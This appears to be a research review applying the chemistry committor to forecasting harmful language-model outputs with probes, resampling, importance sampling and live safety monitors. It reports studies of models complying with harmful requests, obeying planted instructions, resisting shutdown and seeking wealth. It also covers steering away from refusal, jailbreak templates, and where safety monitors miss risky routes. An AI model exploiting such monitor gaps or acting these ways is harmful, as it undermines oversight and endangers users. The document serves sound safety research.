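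The examples cover all four combinations of one or several routes with a linear or nonlinear scalar. Here the scalar counts as linear if q is an increasing function of one linear coordinate.

| | Linear scalar | Nonlinear scalar |
|---|---|---|
| One route | A straight path | A circular path (two linear coordinates) |
| Several routes | Disguise and suffix add up in a + b | Either the disguise or the suffix is enough (two linear coordinates); routes on opposite sides (one linear coordinate) |

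The right-hand column includes two ways for a linear probe to fail. A linear probe works only if one weighted sum is enough to determine q and q always rises with that sum. The circular path and the two routes that each suffice break the first condition, because they need more than one coordinate. The routes on opposite sides need only one coordinate, but the link function has a different shape, since q does not always rise with the sum.

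The distinction affects what an engineer should do when a linear probe performs badly. If only the shape is wrong, the same direction will work with two thresholds, one at each end. If the number of coordinates is wrong, no choice of thresholds on one direction will fully repair the probe, but the repair may still be simple. Where either route is enough, two linear probes could estimate p(a) and p(b) separately, and the formula for q could then combine them.

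One linear direction can still carry the probability when the link function is steep. If q jumps from 0.01 to 0.99 over a tiny range of w·h, it is a highly nonlinear function of the activation, but w·h still ranks every activation correctly.

### Linear in which representation?

Whether q is linear also depends on the quantities from which the weighted sum is taken. Kinetic energy, ½mv², is not a function of any one weighted sum of mass and speed. Use their logarithms instead, and it is a function of ln m + 2 ln v. *Many physical laws are ridge functions* (2016) uses dimensional analysis, the study of physical units, to show that many laws depend on only a few linear combinations of their inputs. (A ridge function is another name for a function of this form.)

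The two-route example works in the same way. Replace a and b by

u = ln(1 + exp(10(a − 0.5))) and v = ln(1 + exp(10(b − 0.5)))

Then q = 1 − exp(−(u + v)), an increasing function of one weighted sum. The points (0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.3), which had the same sum before, now have sums of about 1.32 and 0.25, in the same order as their committors. Both u and v are close to zero below a threshold and rise almost in a straight line above it, so a neural network layer could easily compute something similar. One direction might therefore be enough at a later layer of a language model even if it was not enough at an earlier one.

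When the routes lie on opposite sides, the absolute value |x| is enough to determine q, since the log-odds of q equal 10(|x| − 1), a linear function of |x|. On the circular path, the angle around the circle can be used in the same way.

Even when q depends on a single nonlinear quantity, representing it linearly can take as many coordinates as the activation has entries. Constantine and colleagues work out C for functions of a quadratic expression in the inputs. In a simple case, q depends only on the activation's squared distance from some central point. C then generally has full rank, so an activation with 4,000 entries would need 4,000 linear coordinates.

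A neural network probe usually ends by taking a weighted sum of features it has computed from the activation, so its log-odds are linear in those features. If any features are allowed, we can choose the log-odds of q as the only feature, and the log-odds are then linear in that feature by construction. A claim that one direction carries the probability of a harmful ending is therefore informative only for a stated layer and token position, and for features fixed before anyone fits q.

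## How molecular simulation tests a coordinate and separates routes

Chemists seldom have a formula for the committor of a real molecule, so they test a proposed coordinate by running simulations from many states that share one value of it and comparing where the simulations end. This test applies both to a twist angle and to a direction in a language model's activations.

### The committor distribution test

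A researcher fixes a value of the proposed coordinate, usually one at which about half of all trajectories reach B, and collects many states that share this value but differ in other ways. From each state, the researcher launches many trajectories with fresh random velocities and records the fraction that reach B before A. This fraction estimates the state's committor. The researcher then plots a histogram of the fractions. A single narrow peak supports the coordinate, because it means that states with the same value have similar chances of reaching B first. A broad or two-peaked histogram means that the coordinate gives the same value to states with very different chances.

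*What Rate Theories Compute* (Ruoff, 2026) describes a test by Mullen, Shea and Peters on a sodium ion and a chloride ion in water. They first used the distance between the ions as the coordinate and tested it at the distance where the free energy is highest, the natural place to look for an even chance of separating or rejoining. The histogram of the pairs' chances of separating had two peaks, because some pairs mostly fell back together and others mostly separated, depending on how the surrounding water molecules were arranged.

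Some of the spread in any such histogram is sampling noise. Ruoff warns that this noise must be separated from real differences between states. If a state has committor q, the fraction estimated from n trajectories has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). For q = 0.5, this is 0.05 with 100 trajectories and 0.16 with 10. With a single trajectory per state, every fraction is 0 or 1, so the histogram has two peaks however good the coordinate is.

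To test a direction in a language model, a researcher would group prefixes into narrow bins by their projection on it, then sample rollouts from the prefixes in each bin. If the bins are too wide, q varies within each bin and a good coordinate looks worse than it is.

### How much a summary hides

The test shows the spread at one value of the coordinate. A standard identity from probability theory extends it to all values. Let z be any summary of the state, whether one number or several, and let E[q | z] be the average committor of the states that share a value of z. The distance of a state's committor from the overall average then has two parts:

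q − E[q] = (q − E[q | z]) + (E[q | z] − E[q])

Square both sides and average over all states. The product of the two parts averages to zero, because q − E[q | z] averages to zero at every value of z. That leaves

Var(q) = Var(E[q | z]) + E[Var(q | z)]

The first term on the right is the variance that z explains, and the second is the variance it leaves unexplained. Subtracting the sampling noise from the variance of the histogram in the committor distribution test gives Var(q | z) at the chosen value of z. The second term is the average of Var(q | z) over all values of z.

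Suppose z is either low or high and there are four equally common prefixes. The two with low z have committors of 0.1 and 0.3, and the two with high z have 0.1 and 0.9. The average committor rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as z goes from low to high, but z explains only about a fifth of the variance in the committor (0.0225 of 0.1075). The remaining 0.085 comes from differences between prefixes with the same z.

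Chemists usually test a coordinate where the average committor is 0.5 because a bad coordinate can produce the widest spread of committor values there. If the average at some value of z is m, the variance there can be at most m(1 − m), which is 0.25 for m = 0.5 but only about 0.05 for m = 0.95. A narrow histogram near 0 or 1 is therefore weaker evidence that the coordinate is good than a narrow one near 0.5.

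If the hidden variance is zero, z determines q, but q may not rise steadily with z. When two routes lie on opposite sides of one linear coordinate, the coordinate passes the test at every value, but a linear probe on it fails. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* therefore also requires the average committor to rise along the chosen variables.

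### A crystal that grows in two ways

In that study, a coordinate looked right on average but failed the test. The researchers simulated 6,912 atoms of a molten nickel-aluminium alloy, cooled to 20% below its melting temperature. State A was liquid, with no solid cluster of more than 15 atoms, and state B had a solid cluster of at least 500 atoms. According to classical theory, the size of the largest solid cluster should be enough to describe how the alloy freezes.

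In *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al*, the average committor rose smoothly with cluster size and reached 0.5 at 427 atoms. But when the researchers ran 100 simulations from each of 100 configurations with clusters of exactly that size, the committors covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

Clusters of the same size had different structures. Some had a large share of face-centred cubic crystal and little body-centred cubic, while others had the opposite. These are two regular ways of packing atoms. The researchers interpreted the difference as evidence of two separate routes. The finished solid kept the structure of the cluster it grew from, so someone who cared which crystal formed would have to treat the two structures as separate outcomes and would need a second committor.

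The researchers next added a measure of the cluster's overall order. The average committor was now close to 0.5 both for small, well-ordered clusters of about 320 atoms and for large, loosely ordered ones of about 458. But committors for the 214 small clusters they tested still covered the full range from 0 to 1. Of the 20 further variables they tried on these clusters, only the measures of chemical order (how regularly the nickel and aluminium atoms are arranged around each other) correlated strongly with the committor. The 55 clusters with high chemical order had committors close to 1, and the 54 with low chemical order had committors close to 0.

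The researchers conclude that three variables capture the mechanism. The evidence supports this well for small clusters at the two extremes of chemical order, but neither group included clusters of intermediate order, where the average committor would be nearer 0.5 and the test harder to pass. Chemical order correlated much less with the committor in the large clusters, because they contained a mix of crystal structures that made the measure of order ambiguous.

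The missing variable was not the one that distinguishes the routes. Among the small clusters, the shares of the two crystal structures did not correlate significantly with the committor once size and overall order were fixed. A failed test therefore shows that a coordinate omits something relevant to the outcome, but the missing factor may vary within a single route.

### Why the committor passes its own test

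If the proposed coordinate is q itself, every state with q = 0.3 has a committor of 0.3 by definition, so the histogram is a single spike apart from sampling noise. The hidden variance Var(q | q) is zero at every value of q, however many routes lead to B.

The test penalises a coordinate only for merging states with different committors. A coordinate can merge states on different routes without penalty if their committors are equal, like Upper and Lower in the three-state chain, which both have q = 0.75. So a perfect score is no evidence that there is only one route.

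The complete state also passes the test, and so does q paired with a route label, because extra information can never increase the hidden variance. An engineer can therefore keep a label such as "disguised request" beside q without making the forecast worse, but the label doesn't improve the test result.

### Finding the routes again

One can reverse the test to see the routes, by fixing q and looking at how the physical coordinates are distributed. Strand, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) did this in *From high-dimensional committors to reactive insights* for a particle that moves at random over a two-dimensional energy landscape. Two deep wells are A and B, and two routes connect them. They divided the plane into a 200 × 200 grid, solved the first-step equations for q, and chose a temperature at which both routes matter.

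They then considered only successful trajectories, those that leave A and reach B without first returning to A. For each value of q, they plotted the distributions of the horizontal position x and the vertical position y along these trajectories. The distributions had two peaks, one for each channel. In one channel, y rises until the particle reaches a shallow basin between the wells. In the other, y stays near zero and the particle moves along x over a single pass. The average y at each q would fall between the two channels and describe neither well.

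Plotting one coordinate at a time can miss two routes that differ only in how x and y combine, because each plot may show a single peak. Strand and colleagues suggest also plotting combinations such as x + y and x − y, but someone still has to think of the right combination.

A second method uses the shape of q over the whole space. *Following the Committor Flow* trains a neural network to approximate q and selects states where q is close to 1/2. It follows the gradient of q from each state, uphill to B and downhill to A, and joins the two halves into a path. It then groups similar paths, averages each group, runs new simulations along the averages and retrains the network, repeating these steps until the sampling converges. On a landscape with three wells, the method recovered the two expected paths, an upper one through a shallow well and a lower one over a higher barrier.

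The method derives these paths entirely from the committor, using q and its gradient as functions of position. A map of q over all states contains a good deal of information about the paths, but a single value such as 0.5 still does not identify which path a state is on. A monitor that receives only the current value of q therefore cannot identify the route.

The number of routes also depends on how finely one divides them. For trialanine, a short peptide, an earlier study found five pathways, while *Following the Committor Flow* reports 21. Its method merges paths when simulations often cross from one to the other, so a different threshold for merging could give a different count. Bittracher, Banisch and Schütte (2017), in *Data-driven Computation of Molecular Reaction Coordinates*, point out that transition pathways have no uniformly accepted definition.

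The most direct solution is to label each path. Negedly, Falkner and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning*, studied another two-dimensional landscape with an upper and a lower channel. They defined an indicator g, separate from the committor they were learning, that is 1 for a successful path through the upper channel and 0 for one through the lower. Averaging g over all successful paths gives the share that use the upper channel, while averaging only over successful paths from a particular state gives the route-resolved probability for the upper channel divided by q.

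Negedly and colleagues' second system was a simulated polymer, a chain of seven beads with 11 degrees of freedom. The learned committor agreed closely with reference values, each estimated from 1,000 trajectories. But they had no ready function to distinguish the polymer's channels, so they tracked path length instead. Researchers can therefore have a good estimate of q without yet knowing how to label the routes.

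Their work also shows how sampled data can miss a route. The standard way of sampling successful paths makes each new path by altering the previous one, so it can stay in one channel for a long time. Negedly and colleagues avoid this by generating independent starting points, but their generator may still undersample regions that were poorly represented in its initial training data. A committor learned from samples that lack a route could be badly wrong on that route, even though the true q accounts for it.

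### Progress and mechanism

Chemists use the committor, q, to measure how far a reaction has progressed, and named physical variables to describe how it gets there. Strand and colleagues applied this approach to a simulated gene switch, in which two proteins suppress each other's production and the cell flips between being rich in one and rich in the other. The model has seven chemical species and nearly 2.8 million states, and they solved for q in every state.

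The DNA in this model is usually bound to a pair of molecules of one protein or the other. The plots show that both are equally likely at a committor of only about 0.35, when the switch is less than half complete. To get beyond 0.5, the cell also needs a stock of pairs of the second protein, which stops the DNA from quickly switching back. The number of unpaired molecules of that protein hardly changes during the switch, so it is a poor guide to progress. A value of q alone shows none of this.

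People must be able to interpret the variables. Strand and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complicated combination of variables reproduces q, and the explanation becomes "the reaction proceeds because the reaction proceeds".

When a neural network supplies the committor, researchers need to find out which inputs affect its output. Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026) review their work on this problem in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*. One of their examples is alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that chemists usually describe by two twist angles, φ and ψ. Earlier work had shown that these two angles fail the committor distribution test. Near the supposed halfway point, the committors were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and a peak at 1/2 appeared only when researchers included a third angle, θ.

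Mori and colleagues took 2,000 configurations from the region between the two stable forms and ran 100 short trajectories from each to estimate its committor. They trained a neural network to predict the committor from 90 inputs, the sines and cosines of all 45 twist angles in the molecule. They then applied two attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. LIME varies the inputs slightly around one configuration and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs so that their contributions add up to the prediction.

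Both methods picked out φ and θ. φ contributed most near either stable form, but θ contributed most for configurations with committors between 0.49 and 0.51. Because attribution describes the network rather than the molecule, it could pick out an angle that only correlates with the real cause. The result has some independent support, because states with committors near 1/2 form a much clearer boundary when plotted against φ and θ than against φ and ψ.

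Mori and colleagues also fitted a linear coordinate, a single weighted sum of the same 90 inputs. It passed the test too, with a clear peak at 1/2. But its weights are the same everywhere, so it could not reveal the change from φ to θ. All the configurations also came from one small region between the two forms. *Following the Committor Flow* found more than one pathway for this molecule, and the comparison does not show that the same weights would work on the others.

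A committor measures progress only in a limited sense because, as Ruoff notes, it gives no timescale. A state with q = 0.9 may be about to reach B or may wander for a long time first. A good committor estimate also doesn't guarantee a good surface for counting reactions. When Mullen, Shea and Peters replaced the distance between the ions with a coordinate that predicted the committor better, the transmission coefficient fell from 0.29 to about 0.07. This coefficient corrects the count for trajectories that cross the surface and turn back, so a lower value means a worse surface for counting.

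### Where the analogy is weak

The committor distribution test and the variance split also work for language models, because they require only restarting the process from a chosen state and judging how it ends. Both are easier to apply to text in one respect, because a prefix is the complete state. A molecule's configuration leaves out the velocities of its atoms, so chemists have to average over them.

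Other results depend on assumptions that text generation does not meet. Bittracher and colleagues assume that the process is Markovian, that it eventually visits every region of its space, and that it is reversible in time. They show that the committor is then a good coordinate for a system with two long-lived states. The system leaves the region in between quickly and soon settles into one of the two states, where it loses all trace of how it arrived. After a moderate time, the distribution over configurations is approximately

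q × (settled distribution in B) + (1 − q) × (settled distribution in A)

and depends on the starting point only through q.

A response doesn't settle this way and may spend hundreds of tokens at intermediate values of q. The model also continues to condition on the whole prefix, so a phishing email that began as staff training material can resemble training material throughout. Two prefixes with equal q have the same chance of a harmful ending, but the responses that follow may otherwise have little in common.

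Equilibrium also gives chemists a natural way to weight states, by how often the undisturbed system visits them. Language models have no equivalent weighting, so the variance split depends on the mix of prompts, as does a probe's best output. Suppose a coordinate merges prefixes whose committors are 0.1 and 0.9. If the two kinds are equally common, the hidden variance is 0.16. If the riskier kind makes up only 1% of prefixes, the hidden variance falls to about 0.006, even though the coordinate still gives risky prefixes the same value as the safer ones.

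Computing q does not require reversibility, but the gene switch is irreversible, so Strand and colleagues needed a second calculation to account for where each successful trajectory had come from. That calculation is unnecessary for text generation because every response starts from a prompt. The probability that a response passes through prefix s and is harmful is v(s)q(s), where v(s) is the probability of reaching s. Among prefixes with the same q, this probability is proportional to v(s), so harmful responses pass through them in the same proportions as responses in general. A researcher could therefore look for two-peaked distributions at a fixed q without first collecting harmful responses.

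Methods that follow the gradient of q are harder to transfer to language models. A molecule moves in small steps, so it has to pass through states with committors near 1/2 on its way from A to B, whereas a response can skip them at a single forking token. There may therefore be few prefixes with committors near 1/2 to start from. A path that follows the gradient through activation space may also pass through points that no text produces.

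## Estimating the probability of a harmful ending in language models

To test a direction in a language model the way chemists test a reaction coordinate, researchers need to know q, the probability of a harmful ending, for every prefix in the test. The most direct way to estimate q is to have the model complete each prefix many times.

### Resampling and its error

To estimate q at some point in a response, a researcher cuts the text there, samples M completions and takes the fraction that the judge classes as harmful. Researchers' names for this quantity include behaviour probability, query-risk and harmful reachability. The correspondence with the committor is inferred here from the definitions, since each is the probability that sampling from a fixed prefix leads to one set of endings rather than another.

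With M = 10 completions, the sampling error at q = 0.5 is about 0.16, the same as for molecular trajectories. Ten completions can therefore distinguish a prefix that nearly always leads to a refusal from one that nearly always leads to the phishing email, but not q = 0.5 from q = 0.6.

Small probabilities take far more samples to estimate accurately. The error relative to q is √((1 − q)/(qM)), so reducing it to 10% at q = 0.001 takes about 100,000 completions of a single prefix. With only ten completions, a prefix with q = 0.05 produces no harmful ending about 60% of the time. If all ten are safe, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for q is still about 0.31.

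Sampling more completions only brings the estimate closer to the chosen judge's q. Suppose a careful human reader would classify one response in 1,000 as harmful, and an automatic judge flags all of those plus 1% of the rest. The estimate would then approach 0.011, about eleven times the rate the human reader would find.

### Following the probability through a response

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, estimated the probability that a response would end in a given behaviour, updating the estimate after every sentence. They used four open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. They tested three behaviours with multiple-choice questions: taking a small reward now over a larger one later, seeking wealth, and resisting shutdown. They tested three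 more in free text: helping with a harmful request, obeying an instruction planted in the user's material, and siding with a user whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Only helping with a harmful request is clearly a harmful ending, but the method is the same for all six.

The researchers first sampled ten responses to each prompt. Depending on the model and the behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. The true shares are probably higher, since ten samples often miss an unlikely outcome. They then cut each response after every sentence and sampled ten continuations from each cut (30 for the smallest model, according to the appendix). Each run covered one model and 100 prompts for one behaviour and took 4 to 40 hours on one to four data-centre GPUs, so a live monitor could not use this method.

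Using a probe takes much less computation than resampling. Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from a single layer at the end of each sentence, using one set of 100 prompts for training and another for testing. The average error in the predicted probability was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice behaviours and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 for the others. Binarised accuracy, which is how often the probe's prediction and the resampled estimate fall on the same side of 0.5, ranged from 64% to 91% and was highest for harmful requests. Probes with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reduced the average error by only a few hundredths, so a linear probe could extract most of the information that these larger probes could.

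The scores probably understate how well the probes track q, because the probes are scored against noisy estimates of it. If the true q is 0.6, an estimate from ten continuations is above 0.5 only 63% of the time, so a perfect probe, which returns 0.6, counts as wrong the other 37%. At q = 0.5, such an estimate is off by 0.12 on average, which is within the range of errors for the free-text behaviours. How much of the reported error is noise depends on how many prefixes have a q near 0.5.

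Kortukov and colleagues also trained linear probes only on activations from final answers, by which point the behaviour has either happened or not. These probes were much worse at predicting the outcome from the reasoning. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and nearly disappeared in the answer itself. They conclude that models represent past and future behaviour with different features. But the probes might have done worse on reasoning text even if the features were the same, because they were not trained on it. Either way, a direction found by comparing finished answers predicts q poorly halfway through the reasoning.

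They then used a probe to control the model without changing its activations. The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence, a nonlinear probe scores each one, and the method keeps the candidate with the lowest or highest predicted probability of the behaviour. This should work if the probe ranks the candidates roughly correctly. Since q has no expected drift, repeatedly choosing low-scoring candidates pushes it down.

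For harmful requests, sentence selection changed the percentage of responses in which the model helped as follows:

| Model | Lowest-scoring sentence | No selection | Highest-scoring sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 70.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.7 | 48.3 | 72.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3 | 15.7 | 43.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32.3 | 52.0 | 65.7 |

These results are better evidence for the probes than the accuracy figures are. A probe that only recognised risky prompts would have high accuracy, but it could not steer the response because it would give every candidate sentence for a prompt nearly the same score.

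Selection also damaged the text less than activation steering did. It raised perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) in one of twelve tests on the smallest model, whereas activation steering raised it in nine. But when Kortukov and colleagues used selection to push gpt-oss-20b towards wealth-seeking answers, 18% of its responses no longer followed the required format.

### Scores on text that is still safe

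*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by the Sing Team at Ant Group, describes a live-monitoring probe that reads activations from three layers and scores how unsafe the response is so far at every token. The team also tested whether the score predicts what comes next. They took 500 requests, each with the beginning of a response that annotators had marked as safe, and recorded the score at its last token. They then sampled eight completions of each beginning and had a separate model judge them. Overall, 12% of completions were unsafe, but the rate ranged from about 2% for beginnings with the lowest scores to 43% for those with the highest.

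The response did not yet contain any harmful text for the probe to react to. The probe may have been reacting partly to the request, since a safe opening is more likely to turn harmful after a harmful request than after an innocent one.

The group averages also don't show how much q varies among beginnings with similar scores. In the highest group, every beginning might have a q of 0.43, or 43% of them might be certain to end harmfully and the rest certain not to. The hidden variance would be zero in the first case and about 0.245 in the second. Eight completions per beginning are enough to tell these extremes apart, because beginnings would mostly give three or four unsafe completions in the first case and always none or eight in the second.

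This result is consistent with the finding that probes trained on finished behaviour predict poorly, because the Sing Team's probe was trained partly on prediction. Its training labels apply to whole responses, so the safe opening of a harmful response is also labelled "unsafe". The training method gives such openings less weight but does not remove them.

In a second experiment, the team tested whether the scores could be used to stop risky continuations. They chose 16 safe beginnings from which three to five of the eight completions had been unsafe, and sampled 24 different 64-token continuations from each, giving 384 branches. They scored each branch at its end, sampled eight completions from it, and calculated what share of the remaining completions would be unsafe if the highest-scoring branches had been stopped. Stopping branches at random left this share at about 0.76. Stopping the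 highest-scoring half reduced it to 0.53, the same as stopping the half with the most unsafe completions. Stopping the highest-scoring 90% reduced it to about 0.22, whereas perfect choices would have brought it close to zero.

The figure of 0.76 is odd because between 0.375 and 0.625 of the first completions from these beginnings were unsafe, and ordinary sampling should leave the average q unchanged after 64 more tokens. The difference is too large to be sampling noise. One possible cause is that the 24 continuations had to be distinct, which gives rare continuations as much weight as common ones. The comparison between the probe and random stopping still holds for this set of branches, but the percentages may not apply to ordinary generation.

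Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, train a whole copy of the model, rather than a probe, to forecast the original's behaviour. The copy reads one finished response, including the reasoning, and predicts either how likely the original is to give the same answer if run again or how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. The training labels come from running the original ten times on each prompt and, for the second task, ten more times on each altered prompt. The trained copies were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and were estimated to use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

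Levy and colleagues got worse results when they kept the copy's weights fixed and trained only the part that makes the prediction. That arrangement resembles a probe, so activations may hold information about future behaviour that a small probe cannot easily extract. Neither of their tasks involves harmful endings, though, and a forecaster that needs a finished response would be too late to prevent them.

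### When harmful endings are rare

Importance sampling reduces the number of completions needed for a small q. The idea is to sample from an altered model in which harmful responses are common, then correct for the alteration. Let h(x) be 1 if response x is harmful and 0 if not, and let p(x) and p̃(x) be its probabilities under the original and the altered model. The estimate from M responses of the altered model is

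q ≈ (1/M) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/p̃(xᵢ)

A harmful response that is 50 times as likely under the altered model as under the original counts as 1/50 of a response. The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the altered model by steering the original away from refusal. If the altered model differs too much from the original, the corrections vary so much that the estimate becomes noisy. To limit this, they mix in the original model's next-token probabilities and switch to the original entirely after a set number of tokens. They choose the settings using a small sample of requests.

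The experiments covered five models and 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. For most requests, 1,000 samples from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001.

One refusal reveals little about q. When Llama 3.1 8B always took the most likely token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 ordinary random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Small changes in wording also had large effects. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 0.19 for the worst of 25 paraphrases.

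The check against ordinary sampling leaves out requests for which 10,000 samples contained no harmful response, so it cannot confirm the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 × 10⁻¹². Even ten harmful responses in 10,000 give only a rough estimate of the probability, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

Importance sampling is riskier when several routes lead to the same behaviour. Suppose q is 0.001, with half coming from each of two routes, and steering makes the first route common but leaves the second at 0.0005. A set of 500 samples from the altered model misses the second route 78% of the time, giving an estimate near 0.0005. Otherwise, each response by the second route adds 0.002 to the estimate. The average over many repetitions is still 0.001, but a researcher who runs the method once will usually get about half the true value and see no sign of a problem. Mixing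 in samples from the original model keeps the second route possible but doesn't make it common.

Nazeri and colleagues compute bounds on q instead. Their method searches part of the tree of possible responses, and whenever the text so far counts as harmful, it adds the probability of reaching that point to a running total. Since they treat harm as permanent, every continuation from there is harmful too. The unexplored part of the tree can only add to the total, so the total is a valid lower bound on q. A direction in activation space, computed from example harmful and harmless responses, guides the search. If the direction is poor, the bound will be looser but still valid.

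The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling and a standard confidence interval, so it holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty. The two bounds can be far apart. In one case, after each method had generated about 1,000 tokens, the lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper bound was about 0.05. Three of the four experiments define harm by a short list of words, so a response that mentions a listed word in a warning counts as harmful.

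Kapoor and colleagues measure harmful reachability, the total probability of the harmful continuations, on their small tree. The tree keeps at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps, so it has at most 256 continuations. The result is exact for that tree but omits the discarded branches.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to 100 harmful requests and four models. All four models refused every request when they always took the most likely token, but harmful reachability was 0.211 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether harmful reachability predicts actual behaviour, they combined 30 of the requests with 18 jailbreak templates, sampled 100 completions for each combination and used a different judge to assess them. The rank correlation between harmful reachability and the share of harmful completions ranged from 0.53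 to 0.73 across the models. The small tree is therefore fairly good at ranking prompts by risk, but a rank correlation does not show that a reachability of 0.2 means a 20% chance of a harmful response.

### Critical windows

A critical window is a short stretch of a response in which q changes a great deal. Because q has no expected drift, its changes at different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up. By the end q is either 0 or 1, so if it starts at q₀, the squares of all its changes have an expected sum of

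q₀(1 − q₀)

For q₀ = 0.5, the expected sum of squared changes in q is 0.25. If this is spread evenly over 100 sentences, q changes by about 0.05 per sentence, but if a single sentence accounts for all of it, that sentence changes q by 0.5. The expected sum is the same for all prefixes with the same q₀, whether the changes are spread out or concentrated in a critical window.

Sampling noise can look like a critical window. If q stays at 0.5 and a researcher estimates it twice, from ten completions each time, the two estimates differ by 0.3 or more about 26% of the time, compared with about 3% for 30 completions each. Noise also inflates the sum of squares. With ten completions per estimate, ten successive sentences with q near 0.5 add about 0.5 to the sum, twice the true total for the whole response.

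Kortukov and colleagues give an example in which two responses to the same harmful request begin almost identically, one with "Okay, so I need to" and the other with "Alright, so I need to". After the first sentence, the estimated probability that the model would comply was 70% for one and 40% for the other. If each estimate came from ten completions, a gap this large could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation with the 30 completions that the appendix lists for this model, though the researchers chose the example as an illustration.

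The branches in the *SingProbe Technical Report* are stronger evidence. Stopping the highest-scoring half reduced the unsafe share from 76% to 53%, which means about 99% of completions from the stopped branches were unsafe. The stopped branches all came from beginnings that had led to both safe and unsafe completions, so 64 tokens were enough to make a harmful ending almost certain for these branches.

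Some critical windows are only one token long. Nazeri and colleagues found that after an unlikely token, "IAA", one model went on to give responses they counted as harmful. A probe that reads only at the ends of sentences will register such a change too late, once the sentence is complete. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which may be why a tree only eight tokens deep can rank prompts by the risk of their completions.

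### Equal probabilities on different routes

All these methods count harmful responses without sorting them by route. Even a perfect probe would give the disguised request and the one with the odd suffix the same score if their values of q were equal. The 91% accuracy that Kortukov and colleagues report and the rising unsafe share in the *SingProbe Technical Report* could therefore occur with one route or several, and neither result shows that prefixes with equal scores lie on the same route.

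Kortukov and colleagues have published their resampling data, so a researcher could run the committor distribution test on their probe scores. Even a good result would not show whether prefixes with equal scores lead to the harmful ending by the same route.

To find out how much each route contributes to q, the probability of a harmful ending, someone would have to label each harmful completion by route and estimate each route's probability separately. This takes more sampling than estimating q alone. If q is 0.3, with 0.25 from one route and 0.05 from the other, a sample of ten completions will include none from the second route about 60% of the time.

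## Whether one direction reads the probability in every setting

A linear probe can predict well on the kind of prompt it was trained on and badly on another kind. Either no single direction works for both, or one does and the training data did not reveal it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* calculates exactly the quantity its probes had to predict, so if a probe fails on another kind of prompt, noisy labels cannot be the reason.

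### A running score for yes and no

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, arithmetic questions with a fixed answer format. In the main version, the question is whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model writes two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally a verdict of yes or no, each on its own line.

At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to write each answer next. For a continuation y with tokens y₁ to y_T, the score from prefix s is

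S(y | s) = Σ log p(yₜ | s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the log of the probability that the model writes y straight away. If an answer has several accepted wordings, their probabilities are added before taking the log. The difference between the two answers' scores is

δ(s) = S(yes | s) − S(no | s)

If yes has probability 0.004 and no has probability 0.001, δ is ln 4, or about 1.39, and yes has 80% of their combined probability.

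The model counts as committed from the first token at which δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88), provided that δ never switches sides afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens from then until the verdict. The researchers tested four conditions, then repeated them with stricter templates:

| Condition | Responses | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter templates |
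|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 96 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Changed prompt (new wording and line labels) | 96 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Changed answer words ("affirmative", "negative") | 96 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Changed task (is a + b greater than c + d?) | 64 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The longer leads are less surprising than they look because, in the main version, the line before the verdict already says "even" or "odd". A reader therefore knows the answer before the software that looks for the verdict finds it. A lead of three or four tokens is hardly longer than a line break and a label such as "Verdict:".

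The score tracks what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On the changed task, the model got 10 of the 64 questions wrong. In 8 of those, it had committed to the wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before the verdict.

### Why this score is not a committor

δ compares the two answers as if the model had to give one immediately, whereas a rollout lets it finish its working first. Before the model has added up the numbers, a verdict is a very unlikely next line, and δ shows only which of two unlikely lines is less unlikely.

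Early values of δ can therefore strongly favour the wrong answer. The researchers tried stopping each response as soon as δ was at least 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign for three tokens. In the three conditions about even sums, the answer favoured at that point matched the eventual one only 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. A committor of 0.88 would have been right 88% of the time. The same rule was right 95% of the time on the changed task. Rules tuned on some of the responses were much more accurate on the rest, at 90% to 100% with the stricter templates, but most of them did not stop a response until it was well over half finished.

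The model always took its most likely token in these experiments, so the committor for "yes" was 0 or 1 from the start and never changed. In the conditions about even sums, however, δ changed sign between two and seven times per response on average. The study did not test random sampling.

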